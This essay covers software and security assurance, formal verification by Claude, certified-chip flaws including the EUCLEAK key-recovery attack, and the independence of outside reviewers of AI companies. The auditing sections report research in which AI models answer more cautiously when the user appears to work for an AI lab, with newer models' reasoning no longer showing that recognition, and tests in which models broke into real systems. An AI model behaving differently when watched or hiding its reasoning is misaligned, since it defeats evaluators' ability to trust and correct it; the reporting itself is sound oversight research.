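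Those two sub-claims cover only two of the seven objectives in that part of the guidelines. Rushby suggests that some of the other five are *confidence claims*, which strengthen belief in the main comparison without being steps in it. One is that the requirements are verifiable. If the software requirement read "the doors shall respond appropriately to cyclists", a reviewer could hardly tell whether it matched the system requirement, so a finding that it did would deserve little confidence.

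DO-178C repeats this kind of comparison at each level below, from high-level requirements to more detailed ones, then to source code and finally to the program that runs on the aircraft. Together, these comparisons support the claim that the running program is correct with respect to the system requirements. Rushby contrasts this with a system assurance case, whose top claim is safety or the absence of some particular harm. The aircraft's wider safety assessment covers whether the system requirements themselves are right. If programmers introduce a requirement that doesn't trace to a higher-level one, DO-178C requires them to report it to the people doing that assessment.

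This division fits Rushby's finding that airliner incidents have come from faulty requirements, and no serious one from software that failed to meet them. The industry has become so good at implementing requirements correctly that the remaining problems come from the requirements themselves.

### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

*Formal verification* provides the strongest evidence of conformity, but until recently it was too expensive for almost everyone. An engineer states a property of a program as a theorem and proves it, and a small program called a proof checker confirms every step. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code.

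In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem showed how much less work formal verification now takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the total that Claude wrote at a billion. Nobody needs to read the proofs, because the checker rejects any invalid one and the model has to try again. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had argued that this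 makes proof writing well suited to language models.

Claude started from existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any crash it. No matter how long a fuzz test runs, it tries only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Claude turned each test into a theorem about all inputs up to a size limit. In doing so, it found and patched hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including one in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, that let certain inputs overflow a buffer.

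The table shows the scope of the main result. A memory-safety error occurs when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, and an assertion is a check the programmer wrote into the code.

| | The proofs cover | They leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Property | The program exits normally, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion | Whether its output is correct |
| Inputs | Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
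| Parts of the libraries | What the test programs reach from 239 entry points | Everything else |
| Code | The program compiled for RISC-V processors, after any patches | Unpatched copies, and versions for other processors |
| Surroundings | One thread, a self-contained program, a fixed amount of memory, and a model of the processor and of Linux | Several threads, libraries loaded at run time, faulty hardware |

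The comparison with seL4 makes Claude's result look slightly better than it is. Nearly half of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and the seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification describes, which is much stronger than Claude's no-crash property. But Claude's project also produced a proof that the Linux kernel's implementation of the data compression method zlib conforms to its published specification. Even with a generous allowance for the difference in difficulty, going from decades of expert labour on one kernel to a few weeks for 123 libraries is an enormous change. Proofs are also being extended to more hardware. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof covering a whole Linux program on x86, a processor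 family that is harder to model than RISC-V and much more widely used.

Anyone who relies on such a proof also has to trust the proof checker, its logic and the statement of the theorem. The Ethereum Foundation describes a further risk in a different project, which uses the proof system Lean. Lean translates what a person writes into a simpler language before checking it. A bug in the translation can't make a false theorem pass, but it could make the checker accept a valid proof of something other than what the person meant.

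In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude that specifications and models become the bottleneck as proofs become easier to produce. In Anthropic's project, for example, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it conforms to a formal description of how Python behaves. The team then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases. The remaining programs, roughly 850, all behaved differently because of known edge cases. The proof couldn't have revealed these differences, because it showed only that the interpreter matched the formal description.

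A proof that the shuttle's door controller never crashes would still be valuable, particularly if a crash would release the lock, and it would support one sub-claim near the bottom of the safety case. But a controller that never crashes could lock the doors when it should open them, and vice versa. Programmers call this a *logic bug*, and Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

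### What does a pedestrian look like?

The door controller's requirement refers to a sensor reading, so an engineer can compare the code with it. The shuttle's vision software has to decide whether a camera image contains a person, and nobody knows how to write that requirement in terms of pixels. People use wheelchairs, carry mattresses, crouch to tie their shoes and wear costumes. "Brake for pedestrians" is a good safety requirement, but engineers can't turn it into a software requirement precise enough to check the code against.

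Developers fill the gap with examples. They label images that contain people and train a neural network until it gives mostly the right answers. The labels amount to a partial specification because they specify the right answer only for those images. Even at 100 by 100 pixels, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

The usual checks that a program meets its requirements are much weaker for a neural network. A reviewer can't trace any of the network's millions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, back to a requirement, so she can't show that the network contains nothing extraneous. Engineers also measure how much of a program their tests have run, but a typical network runs nearly the same instructions on every image, so a single photograph of a wall may exercise almost all of them. Formal proof doesn't supply the missing requirement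 either. Claude could perhaps prove that the vision program never crashes on any image under 64 MB, but the program might still label every child a litter bin. Researchers can sometimes prove that small changes to an image won't change a network's answer, but this doesn't show that the answer is correct.

Conventional software has the same problem to some extent. Whether a plane is on the ground is also a fact about the world, and the A320's designers had to define it in terms of leg loads and wheel speeds. But they wrote those criteria down, so anyone could read "6.3 tonnes on each leg" and ask what would happen if one leg touched down first in the rain. The network's criteria for "pedestrian" are spread over its weights, so nobody can read and question them in the same way.

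Conformity to a specification therefore can't support the safety claim for the vision software. The company can measure how often the software misses people under the stated conditions, subject to the usual limitations of counting trials, or it can rely on the radar brake to contain the misses, as the Therac-20's circuits contained its fault. The brake would need its own hazard analysis, because a brake that stops for plastic bags will surprise the drivers behind. Suppose it lowers the limit the company can support for collisions in which the shuttle drives into someone from 0.5 to 0.1 per million kilometres, but raises the limit for collisions in which someone runs into the shuttle from 0.3 to 0.9. With 0.1 for the doors, the total rises from 0.9 to 1.1, and the company can no longer support its main claim, even though the brake meets its specification every time.

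## How does safety assurance depend on security assurance?

So far the shuttle has had to cope with ice, low sun and fast cyclists, but nobody has tried to make it crash. Its safety case doesn't mention attackers. The company is therefore assuming that nobody will attack the shuttle or that any attack will fail, and the town council has seen no evidence for either assumption.

*Security assurance* is assurance that a system meets its protection goals against deliberate attack. The best-known standard for it is the Common Criteria (2022), also published as ISO/IEC 15408. It defines assurance as "grounds for confidence" that a product meets its *security functional requirements*, the list of protections it is supposed to provide. Most of these concern confidentiality, integrity or availability. On the shuttle, that could mean that passengers' journeys stay private, that nobody tampers with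 the software, and that the control room can always reach the vehicle. Like software assurance, security assurance is confidence that a product conforms to a list, so it doesn't cover any protection the list omits.

### Accidents and attacks

As a rule of thumb, safety concerns the harm a system does to its surroundings, and security concerns the harm its surroundings do to the system. In *此安全非彼安全*, Zhao (2026) takes this rule from Bloomfield and Rushby and compares the two fields in detail. The first four rows below adapt that comparison to the shuttle.

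| | Safety | Security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of trouble | Faults, weather, mistakes, limits of the design | People who want something and change their methods to get it |
| What engineers look for | Hazards, such as doors that open across a cycle lane | Threats, such as someone sending the shuttle false software |
| Usual method | Hazard analysis | A *threat model*, which lists the possible attackers, their aims and their ways in |
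| Typical evidence | Failure rates, braking trials | Blocked attack routes, break-in tests, repaired weaknesses |
| Why a flaw might be tolerable | It seldom matters in normal use | Exploiting it takes more effort than the attacker can spare |

The last row shows why a good driving record is poor evidence about attacks. Suppose a certain pattern of stripes next to a cyclist makes the vision software miss her, and that in ordinary traffic this causes one collision in a billion kilometres. The flaw adds 0.001 collisions per million kilometres, against a limit of one. Three million kilometres of driving would almost certainly not reveal it, and a claim about accidents can still be true despite it. But an attacker who learns of the pattern can paint it on the wall beside the hospital crossing, where the shuttle will pass it on every trip.

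Calculations from failure rates assume that future conditions will resemble those in the test, but an attacker looks for the worst conditions and creates them. The calculations also assume that failures are independent. This doesn't hold for attacks, because one false update could reach all 75 shuttles, whereas the same rare fault is unlikely to develop in all of them on the same morning. An attack-free record looks much the same whether the shuttle can resist attacks or nobody has tried one, so its likelihood ratio for a claim about resistance is close to one. Records of attempted attacks are more useful because they show what criminals commonly try, but they can't be used to predict the first use of a new method.

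A security claim therefore has to specify the attacker. The Common Criteria use the term *attack potential* for the effort needed to exploit a weakness, which depends on factors such as the attacker's expertise, resources and motivation, and how long the opportunity lasts. The claim that nobody can install false software on the shuttle is too strong to prove, but hired testers can try to refute the claim that nobody can do it without inside help, using less than €50,000 of equipment and less than a month of work.

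### What an evaluation level measures

A separate part of the Common Criteria (2022) defines seven *evaluation assurance levels*, which mainly describe how thoroughly evaluators have examined a product, not how secure it is. The 2012 edition of the Common Criteria explains that more evaluation effort gives more assurance, and that evaluators can add effort by covering more of the product (scope), looking at finer detail (depth) or working more formally (rigour). The table summarises what each level adds.

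| Level | What evaluators examine | Attack potential the product must withstand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The finished product and its manuals, with no need for the developer's help | None stated |
| 2 | Also design information and the developer's own tests | Basic |
| 3 | Also fuller test coverage, and controls on the place of development | Basic |
| 4 | Also the implementation, such as source code | Enhanced-basic |
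| 5 | Also a more structured design, described in semi-formal notation | Moderate |
| 6 | Also a mathematical model of selected security policies | High |
| 7 | Also a formal high-level design, with all the developer's test results confirmed | High |

Most of the higher levels also demand resistance to stronger attackers, as the right-hand column shows. But only the examination changes between levels 2 and 3, and between levels 6 and 7.

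The table doesn't show what the product protects, because the developer states that in a separate document called the *security target*. Suppose the shuttle's radio has a level 6 certificate for keeping messages secret. If the security target doesn't mention forged messages, the certificate provides no evidence that the radio would reject one, and a level 2 radio evaluated against forgery might suit the shuttle better. In practice, level 7 is limited to products with tightly focused security functions, so the most thorough examinations cover relatively narrow claims.

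The Common Criteria warn buyers that an evaluation is meaningful only for the properties the evaluators examined and the methods they used. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), the latest edition of the standard's first part, keeps the warning. The standard also does not cover some things the council would care about, including how the company vets its staff and locks its depot.

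### Two flaws in certified chips

A *secure element* is a small chip that stores secret keys and must protect them even when an attacker is holding it. Manufacturers put these chips in bank cards, passports and computers. Evaluators examine them more strictly than almost any other product, but independent researchers have still found serious flaws in them.

In 2017 Nemec, Sys and colleagues described ROCA, a flaw in the code that Infineon's chips used to generate keys for RSA, a widely used encryption method. The code chose its secret prime numbers from too small a set, so an attacker could work out many private keys from the matching public keys without access to the chip. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) counts ROCA among the most important flaws that outsiders have found in certified devices in recent years.

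Roche, who works at the French security company NinjaLab, then found another flaw in Infineon's chips. It concerns digital signatures, which prove that a message came from the holder of a private key. To sign a message, the chip picks a fresh secret number k and uses it with its private key d to calculate

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N

Here h is a digest of the message, N is a public constant, and r and s together form the signature. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the formula and get the private key:

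d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod N

The time Infineon's chips took to calculate k⁻¹ varied slightly with k. Roche held a probe next to a chip, recorded its electromagnetic signals while it signed, and recovered the key from the timing. The attack takes a few minutes with the device and about a day of computing afterwards. The basic equipment cost about €10,000. Roche also used an oscilloscope costing about €30,000, but thought a cheaper one would have worked.

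The flaw had existed for more than 14 years. Between 2010 and 2024, the affected chips and code passed about 80 Common Criteria evaluations, all at the two highest grades of vulnerability analysis. If each evaluation had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all 80 missing it would be 0.95⁸⁰, or about 1.7%. So either each evaluation's chance of finding it was much lower than 5%, or the evaluators tended to miss the same things.

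The evaluators probably shared a blind spot. The chips used a version of Euclid's algorithm to calculate k⁻¹, and Roche knew of no earlier attack of this kind on it. He quotes a 2020 paper that describes the algorithm as safe for that reason. Evaluators who believed this would have had little reason to spend months on that calculation, so the eightieth evaluation probably added almost no evidence about it beyond the first.

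These two cases don't show how often certification fails, because the public rarely hears about flaws that evaluators find and manufacturers fix before a product goes on sale. EUCLEAK is also hard to use, because the attacker has to get hold of the device, open its case and, for many accounts, know the owner's password. Roche still recommends using an affected YubiKey, a popular login device, rather than no such device. Even so, the fact that 80 evaluations found no flaw is much weaker evidence of security than it sounds.

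### A false update on route R

Suppose the shuttle company sends new software to its vehicle over the mobile network. The vision software gives each object a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a real obstacle, and the shuttle brakes for anything above 0.5. An attacker sends a false update that raises this threshold to 0.95. The false software still reports itself as version 4.2. (Zhao uses a similar attack to show how a security threat can defeat a safety claim.)

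The sub-claim that the shuttle drives into someone less than 0.5 times per million kilometres immediately loses its support. The results of the detection and braking trials are still accurate for version 4.2, but the shuttle no longer runs that version.

The sub-claim about people running into the shuttle still holds under this attack, because a shuttle that brakes less often surprises the drivers behind it less often. If the attacker instead lowers the threshold to 0.05, the shuttle brakes for shadows and vans run into the back of it. The sub-claim about the doors still holds only if the false update can't also change the door controller.

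The main claim may still be true, because a collision under the false software falls outside the stated conditions, just as a collision at 45 km/h does. To close this loophole, the company has to turn the condition about version 4.2 into a separate claim: throughout 2027, the shuttle runs only software the company has released, even if an attacker of a stated strength tries to change it.

A rough calculation shows how strong this new claim must be. The safety case supports a rate of 0.9 injury collisions per million kilometres with genuine software. Suppose the rate with the false software is 40. If an attack would last all year, its probability must be below 0.1 / 39.1, or about one in 390, to keep the expected rate under one. If the company can remove the false software within a day, even a certain attack would raise the expected rate only to about 1.01. Fast detection therefore helps a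 great deal, although an attacker could choose the busiest day of the year and do more damage than this average implies. The company can't estimate the probability of an attack from a year without one, so it has to base its argument on how difficult an attack would be.

Part of the evidence would show that the shuttle installs an update only if it carries the company's digital signature. The company could hire testers to try installing unsigned, altered and outdated updates, and it could prove mathematically that the program that checks updates rejects any without a valid signature.

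The company also has to protect the private key it uses to sign updates. The shuttle can check a signature without any secret, so this key can stay at the company's office. The council would want to know who can use it and whether two people have to approve each release. If the company kept the key on a chip with the EUCLEAK flaw, someone who borrowed the signing device for a few minutes could later sign updates that every shuttle would accept. The proof about the checking program would still be correct, because the false updates would have valid signatures.

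To detect an attack, the company could add a small separate computer that calculates a fingerprint of the running software every morning and compares it with the fingerprint of the released version. The version number the shuttle reports isn't enough, since an attacker's software can report any number. The radar brake would also limit the harm if it had no network connection, but that is another claim that needs evidence. In 2026 several AI developers ran cybersecurity tests assuming that their models had no internet access, and the models broke into real systems because the assumption was false.

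### "If it's not secure, it's not safe"

Bloomfield (2024) opens the talk *Using Assurance Cases for a Go/No Go Decision* with this principle and refers to guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority. According to Zhao, the authority considers a safety case incomplete if it ignores the effects of security.

Taken literally, the principle is too strong. If a thief can copy the shuttle's passenger list, the shuttle isn't fully secure, but the theft doesn't make a collision more likely. Zhao takes the principle to mean that a security problem can defeat a safety argument when an attack can reach something the argument relies on, such as the vision threshold. The reverse principle, that a secure system is safe, is wrong. The braking logic at Warsaw would have delayed the Airbus's braking just as long even if no attacker could have tampered with it.

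Safety and security are harder to distinguish in Chinese because engineers use the word *anquan* (安全) for both. Zhao, of Wuhan University, wants technical writers to reserve *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* (安保), which refers to protection and guarding, for security. In the example of the false update, Zhao worries that reviewers who see only an "*anquan* problem" may check whether the hazard analysis is complete but never ask for a threat model or evidence about signatures.

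Zhao would leave the names of laws and existing standards unchanged, and suggests that authors give the official name first and then add the new term. The worry is plausible, but it rests on an example, not a count of reviews that went wrong. A separate word makes it easier to ask about attackers, but English-speaking engineers have both "safety" and "security" and can still leave attackers out of a safety case, as the shuttle company did.

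### When safety and security conflict

Security engineers want to fix a known weakness as soon as possible, but safety engineers want to check a changed system before anyone relies on it. Roche told Infineon about the EUCLEAK flaw on 19 April 2024, and Infineon had a working patch by 26 July. As far as NinjaLab knew, the patch had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation when Roche published the attack in September, so the certified version still had the known flaw.

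The shuttle company could face the same problem. If a security patch changes the emergency brake's software, the company has to repeat its 2,995 trials, which take more than ten days of continuous testing. Until they are finished, it can run the old software with a known weakness, run the new software with a brake that hasn't been retested, or park the shuttle. It can avoid many of these delays by keeping the brake's software separate from anything that connects to the network, so that most patches don't affect the brake. For the remaining patches, the company and the council could agree in advance on a temporary rule, such as driving at 10 km/h with an attendant on board until the trials are finished.

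The doors are a harder case. If the power fails during a fire, passengers need to get out, so safety engineers want the doors to fail open. But then anyone who can cut the power can open them, perhaps while the shuttle is moving beside a cycle lane. Doors that fail locked would keep an attacker out but could trap passengers in a fire. A mechanical inside handle that works without power, but only when the wheels have stopped, would solve most of this problem. The outside could stay locked, with a key for the fire brigade, although the company would have to keep track of the keys.

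Attackers can also exploit a safety feature that works as intended. A random sensor fault is unlikely to stop the shuttle on a level crossing, but an attacker can wait until it gets there and then use a radio jammer to stop it. Zhao gives other examples of safety features that give attackers a way in, including remote diagnostic connections, emergency maintenance passwords and the update channel.

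### One case or two?

For road vehicles, the ISO 26262 standard requires safety cases and the newer ISO/SAE 21434 requires security cases, according to *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (Mohamad, 2023). Mohamad thinks carmakers can apply their experience with safety cases to security but should be careful about the differences between the two.

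A company can combine the two in one *joint* case, with security claims placed directly under the safety claims that need them. A reviewer can then trace the argument from the claim about the signing key to the claim about the cyclist. Conflicts such as the one over the doors are also easier to notice, because both requirements appear in the same document. But few reviewers know both fields well, and the company may have to revise the whole case whenever someone discovers a new attack. The company may also want to keep details of its defences secret, which is a problem if residents are meant to be able to read the safety case.

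The alternative is two linked cases, each with its own experts and revision schedule. Zhao reports that Johnson and Kelly, who developed a framework for this, attribute much of the difficulty of combining safety and security to differences in process, information, language and professional philosophy. They recommend that the two teams work fairly independently and exchange information at set points.

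Linked safety and security cases can fail if one assumes more than the other has shown. The safety team might assume that no false software reaches the shuttle, while the security team has shown only that an attacker with basic skills can't install any as long as the depot is locked. Each case could be sound on its own terms, yet neither would cover a skilled attacker or an unlocked depot. Mohamad's research suggests this worry is realistic, since companies mostly handled security evidence within individual teams, without an organisation-wide framework, and their difficulties were more organisational than technical.

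For the shuttle, two linked cases seem better, mainly because the list of known attacks will change much faster than the evidence about the brakes. Both cases should state the claim about genuine software in the same words, including its assumptions about the attacker's strength and the locked depot. The safety team should mark every sub-claim that depends on that claim. If researchers announce a flaw in the chip that holds the signing key, the security team can tell the safety team the same day, and the council can decide whether to run the shuttle the next morning.

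## Who counts as an independent reviewer, and what must they see?

The shuttle company wrote its own safety case, and its own teams decided which doubts to pursue. The town council employs no brake engineers or cryptographers, so it wants somebody else to check the company's reasoning before it votes.

In *What is independent safety assurance (ISA)?*, the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, defines independent safety assessment as a judgement by someone separate from the people who design, develop or operate the system. The assessor must judge whether the safety requirements are adequate for the planned use and whether the system meets them. An assessor who only checked the Airbus's braking software against its requirements would have passed it before the Warsaw accident. The definition doesn't specify who chooses or pays the assessor, although either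 can affect the judgement.

### Kinds of independence

ISO/IEC's 2020 vocabulary for conformity assessment distinguishes reviewers by their relation to the system. The *first party* provides it, a *second party* has an interest in using it, and a *third party* is independent of the provider and has no interest in using it. On route R, the first party is the company's safety office, the second is the council's traffic engineer, and the third is an outside firm. The council's engineer has no reason to protect the company, but she may feel pressure to approve the shuttle if the mayor has promised it by spring.

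An outside firm can also lack independence, in three different ways. The technical, managerial and financial independence that NASA expects of its separate checkers are distinct properties:

- *Technical independence* means that the reviewers didn't help build the system and work out for themselves what could go wrong, instead of starting from the company's hazard list.
- *Managerial independence* means that they decide what to examine and how, and report without the company's permission.
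- *Financial independence* means that the developer doesn't control their budget.

A professor who has never met the shuttle's engineers may be technically independent, but she isn't financially independent if the company can cancel her contract for asking about the doors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes the opposite case, an audit firm that reviews safety controls it helped design. That firm isn't technically independent, even if someone else pays it.

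People in separate organisations can still think alike. About 80 evaluations missed the flaw in Infineon's chips, probably because the evaluators shared a belief about which calculations were safe. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about AI, where evaluators and developers' staff often move in the same circles and share ideas about which risks matter. As an example of how small those circles are, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, discloses that one of its authors has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers OpenAI. Those moves don't show that the report is biased, but they help explain why a reviewer might think about future employers.

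### What the reviewer must see

The reviewer needs to know exactly which version of the system she is examining. *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016), by British safety assessors in the ISA Working Group, advises that the formal assessment apply only to the final version of a safety case, however many drafts the assessor has read. Otherwise a company could replace an argument with a weaker one after the reviewer had approved it.

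Versions are harder to pin down for AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have updated models during an evaluation, and have swapped in weaker ones without notice when their servers were overloaded. Relaxing a filter or adding a tool can also change what the same model does. Developers usually run several systems at once, so a reviewer who sees only the best-behaved one may judge it accurately but still give a misleading impression of the company.

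She also needs the raw evidence. A company might write in its summary that the shuttle stopped in all 200 trials without mentioning that the crew restarted six runs after a sensor error. With the logs, she can decide for herself whether those six were failures. But a company can also hide a problem by handing over too many documents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people, who can tell them which ten documents to read.

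If the company lists its assumptions, nobody can apply the reviewer's finding to conditions she never examined. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to hold only for a stated version, use and group of users, and to list whatever the reviewer left out. The same AI model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and a favourable finding about the emails would be no reason to trust it to screen applicants.

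Contrary results include failed trials, near misses, complaints and internal objections. Giving the reviewer access to them stops the company from running five trials and reporting only the one that went well. But a reviewer can't ask for a result she doesn't know exists, so she needs a rule for what to conclude when evidence is missing. Kalkar and colleagues would let her conclude that the evidence is insufficient, so that a company can't pass by withholding results. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors may do.

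Sometimes the company doesn't control the evidence a reviewer needs. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency couldn't give state auditors complete or timely data about its own algorithm because it relied on an outside developer to produce the data. The council should therefore make sure its reviewer can question the firm that made the shuttle's camera.

The right to run new tests partly addresses Leveson's worry about trials nobody thought to run, because the reviewer may think of some. The reviewer should keep her tests secret from the company until she has finished. Brundage and colleagues also want developers to promise not to train their models on an auditor's questions, since a model trained on the answers will do well whether or not it is safe.

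Secrecy may not be enough when testing AI models. Krywko reports that researchers at the non-profit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI lab. Older models' written reasoning sometimes included a statement that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. A reviewer can make some tests look like ordinary use, but she can't yet be sure that the disguise works.

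### The right to publish

If reviewers have no right to publish, the company can commission several reviews and release only the most favorable, just as it could with its trials. The council can prevent this by requiring the company to register each review before it starts and to publish every result.

The company should still be able to correct mistakes. The ISA Working Group would let it comment on a draft report but not veto it or demand changes. Secrets are harder to deal with, because a public report on the shuttle shouldn't explain how to steal the signing key.

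In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and giving them the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not a finding that was merely unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that reserving any such right defeats the purpose of safety review. That seems too strong, since publishing some findings would help attackers, but "proprietary" is vague and the company would decide which criticism of itself the word covers. One solution is for a reviewer who has read the full text to state publicly whether the cuts were reasonable, as METR, a non-profit evaluator, has done for an AI developer's report. Kalkar and colleagues suggest sending the full report to an oversight body and publishing a statement of the scope, result and limits.

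These rights are most useful if the parties agree on them before the work begins. If the shuttle company can narrow the terms halfway through, it will be most tempted to do so just after the reviewer finds a problem. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators get the same access as the developer's senior staff who do similar work, and warns that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's notes could undermine the assessment.

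### How much work lies behind an opinion

Two reviewers can both report "no serious problems" after very different amounts of work. Accountants therefore state a level of assurance. For *limited assurance*, they mostly ask questions and look for figures that don't fit, then report that nothing they saw suggests the accounts are wrong. For *reasonable assurance*, they test records and controls in more depth and give a positive opinion that the accounts are fair. Even the stronger opinion isn't a guarantee, and Brundage and colleagues note that the public has long expected more protection against fraud than auditors promise.

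A reviewer's chance of finding a badly handled hazard depends partly on how many hazards she examines. Suppose the shuttle's safety case lists 60 hazards and the company has handled three of them badly. If she examines ten at random, she has a 43% chance of picking at least one of those three, and she has to examine 38 to raise that chance to 95%. She also has to recognise a bad one when she sees it, which depends on how closely she looks. The ISA Working Group calls how much she examines *coverage* and how closely she examines it *depth*. A light check of a calculation involves judging whether the answer is plausible, while a deep one involves repeating the calculation by a different method.

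It makes sense to review a system more closely when the risk is greater, but the reviewer can't rely on the safety case's own estimate of that risk, because a serious mistake in the case may be making the risk look small. The Working Group instead tells assessors to consider how likely the case is to contain such mistakes and how much harm the system could do at worst. The shuttle company's figure of 0.9 injury collisions per million kilometres therefore doesn't justify a light review.

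Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. The costs are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Time and access | Cost | What the auditors could still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, testing the system from outside with some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months, with partial access to the system's internals, safety cases and staff | $1 million or more | Problems in places they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
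| 3, high | Several years, with access to all models, training data and relevant staff | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous, with surprise inspections and tests of the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of cheating |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for every developer near the frontier and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they judged that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. Like the evaluation levels for secure chips, these levels rate the examination, not the safety of the product, so an auditor could conclude at level 3 that a company's safeguards are terrible.

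An ordinary audit of a company's accounts is meant to catch large misstatements, whether they come from error or fraud. At level 2, the near-term goal for the most powerful AI systems, the auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Level 2 therefore starts from more trust in the company than its shareholders would accept in an audit of its accounts.

### Knowledge, loyalty and the next contract

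The people who know a system best usually have the most to lose from an unfavourable report. A shuttle engineer knows which sensor fails in the cold, but she may own shares in the company and want to keep her job. An outsider has no such stake but may never hear about the sensor. Reviewers who are both knowledgeable and independent are especially scarce in AI, where Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time for specialised outside evaluators. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team.

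Amodei's embedded evaluators would learn much more than visitors do. But they would also work and socialise with the staff, and Chiodo expects they would find it hard to criticise people who had become almost friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". A company could reduce this risk by rotating the evaluators and having someone who doesn't work on site write the final report, although each new evaluator would have to learn the system.

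Money is a more obvious problem. Brundage and colleagues want a fee that doesn't depend on the result, but they recognise that an auditor may still soften a report to win the next contract. In other fields, rules treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's income. An audit firm that earned all its income equally from the six companies in the White House accord would get about 17% from each, so it would need other clients to stay under either limit.

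Unpaid reviewers can also depend on developers. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and researchers who probe too hard risk losing that access or facing legal threats. Access can also stop without a dispute. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) recalls that Anthropic did not give Britain's AI Security Institute pre-release access to Mythos 5.1, and that Amodei committed the company to embedded evaluators only days later.

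### Remedies

*Accreditation* means that an outside body checks reviewers' competence and independence and can withdraw their accreditation. Under SB 813, which California passed in September 2026, a state agency will designate reviewers who show expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers don't have to use them. Accreditation keeps out incompetent firms, but an accredited firm still wants its client to hire it again. Accreditation also requires agreed methods to test reviewers on, which AI evaluation largely lacks.

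If a regulator appoints the reviewer, the company can't choose a lenient one, and a reviewer who wants another contract has to please the regulator instead. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require an expert review of a financial firm at the firm's expense, and Kalkar and colleagues adapt the idea for disputed findings about AI. But the regulator has to know enough to choose well, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep the necessary experts.

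Under *pooled funding*, every developer pays into a fund that an administrator uses to hire reviewers, so no developer pays its own reviewer directly. Developers could still press the administrator to keep their contributions low, and reviewers might still hope for jobs with the developers. Brundage and colleagues also consider payment by insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. But they found little evidence on how well any of these models work and don't recommend one yet.

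Liability makes careless reviewers pay for the harm that results. This encourages thorough work, but also narrow scopes and long disclaimers. A draft federal bill of June 2026 would protect licensed reviewers from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That would probably protect even a reviewer who neglected to open the logs. Brundage and colleagues' version seems better because it protects reviewers only if they follow established good practice.

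*Publicly repeatable tests* reduce the need to trust any reviewer. If the company publishes its braking test procedure, a rival or a suspicious resident can hire a track and repeat the test. The method works less well for AI, because developers can train models on published tests, and some tests of biological weapons capabilities would be dangerous to publish. Outsiders also can't run public tests on a model that a company uses only internally.

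For route R, the council could combine several of these quite cheaply by choosing an accredited reviewer itself, having the company pay the fee into an account the council controls, and publishing the braking procedure. The reviewer would still have to read the evidence properly, which the independent adviser on the safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft failed to do.

### The rules on outside AI reviewers in 2026

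The first two rules in the table require much less of outside review than the third permits.

| Rule | Who picks the reviewer | Access guaranteed | What becomes public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Each company | None specified | No report required |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | The developer, if it wants one | No right for outsiders to test models | The developer's safety framework and a report on each new model, with redactions |
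| EU AI Act (enforceable for these models since August 2026) | The AI Office, which can test models itself or appoint experts | Documents on demand and, for an evaluation, the model | No duty to publish an evaluation |

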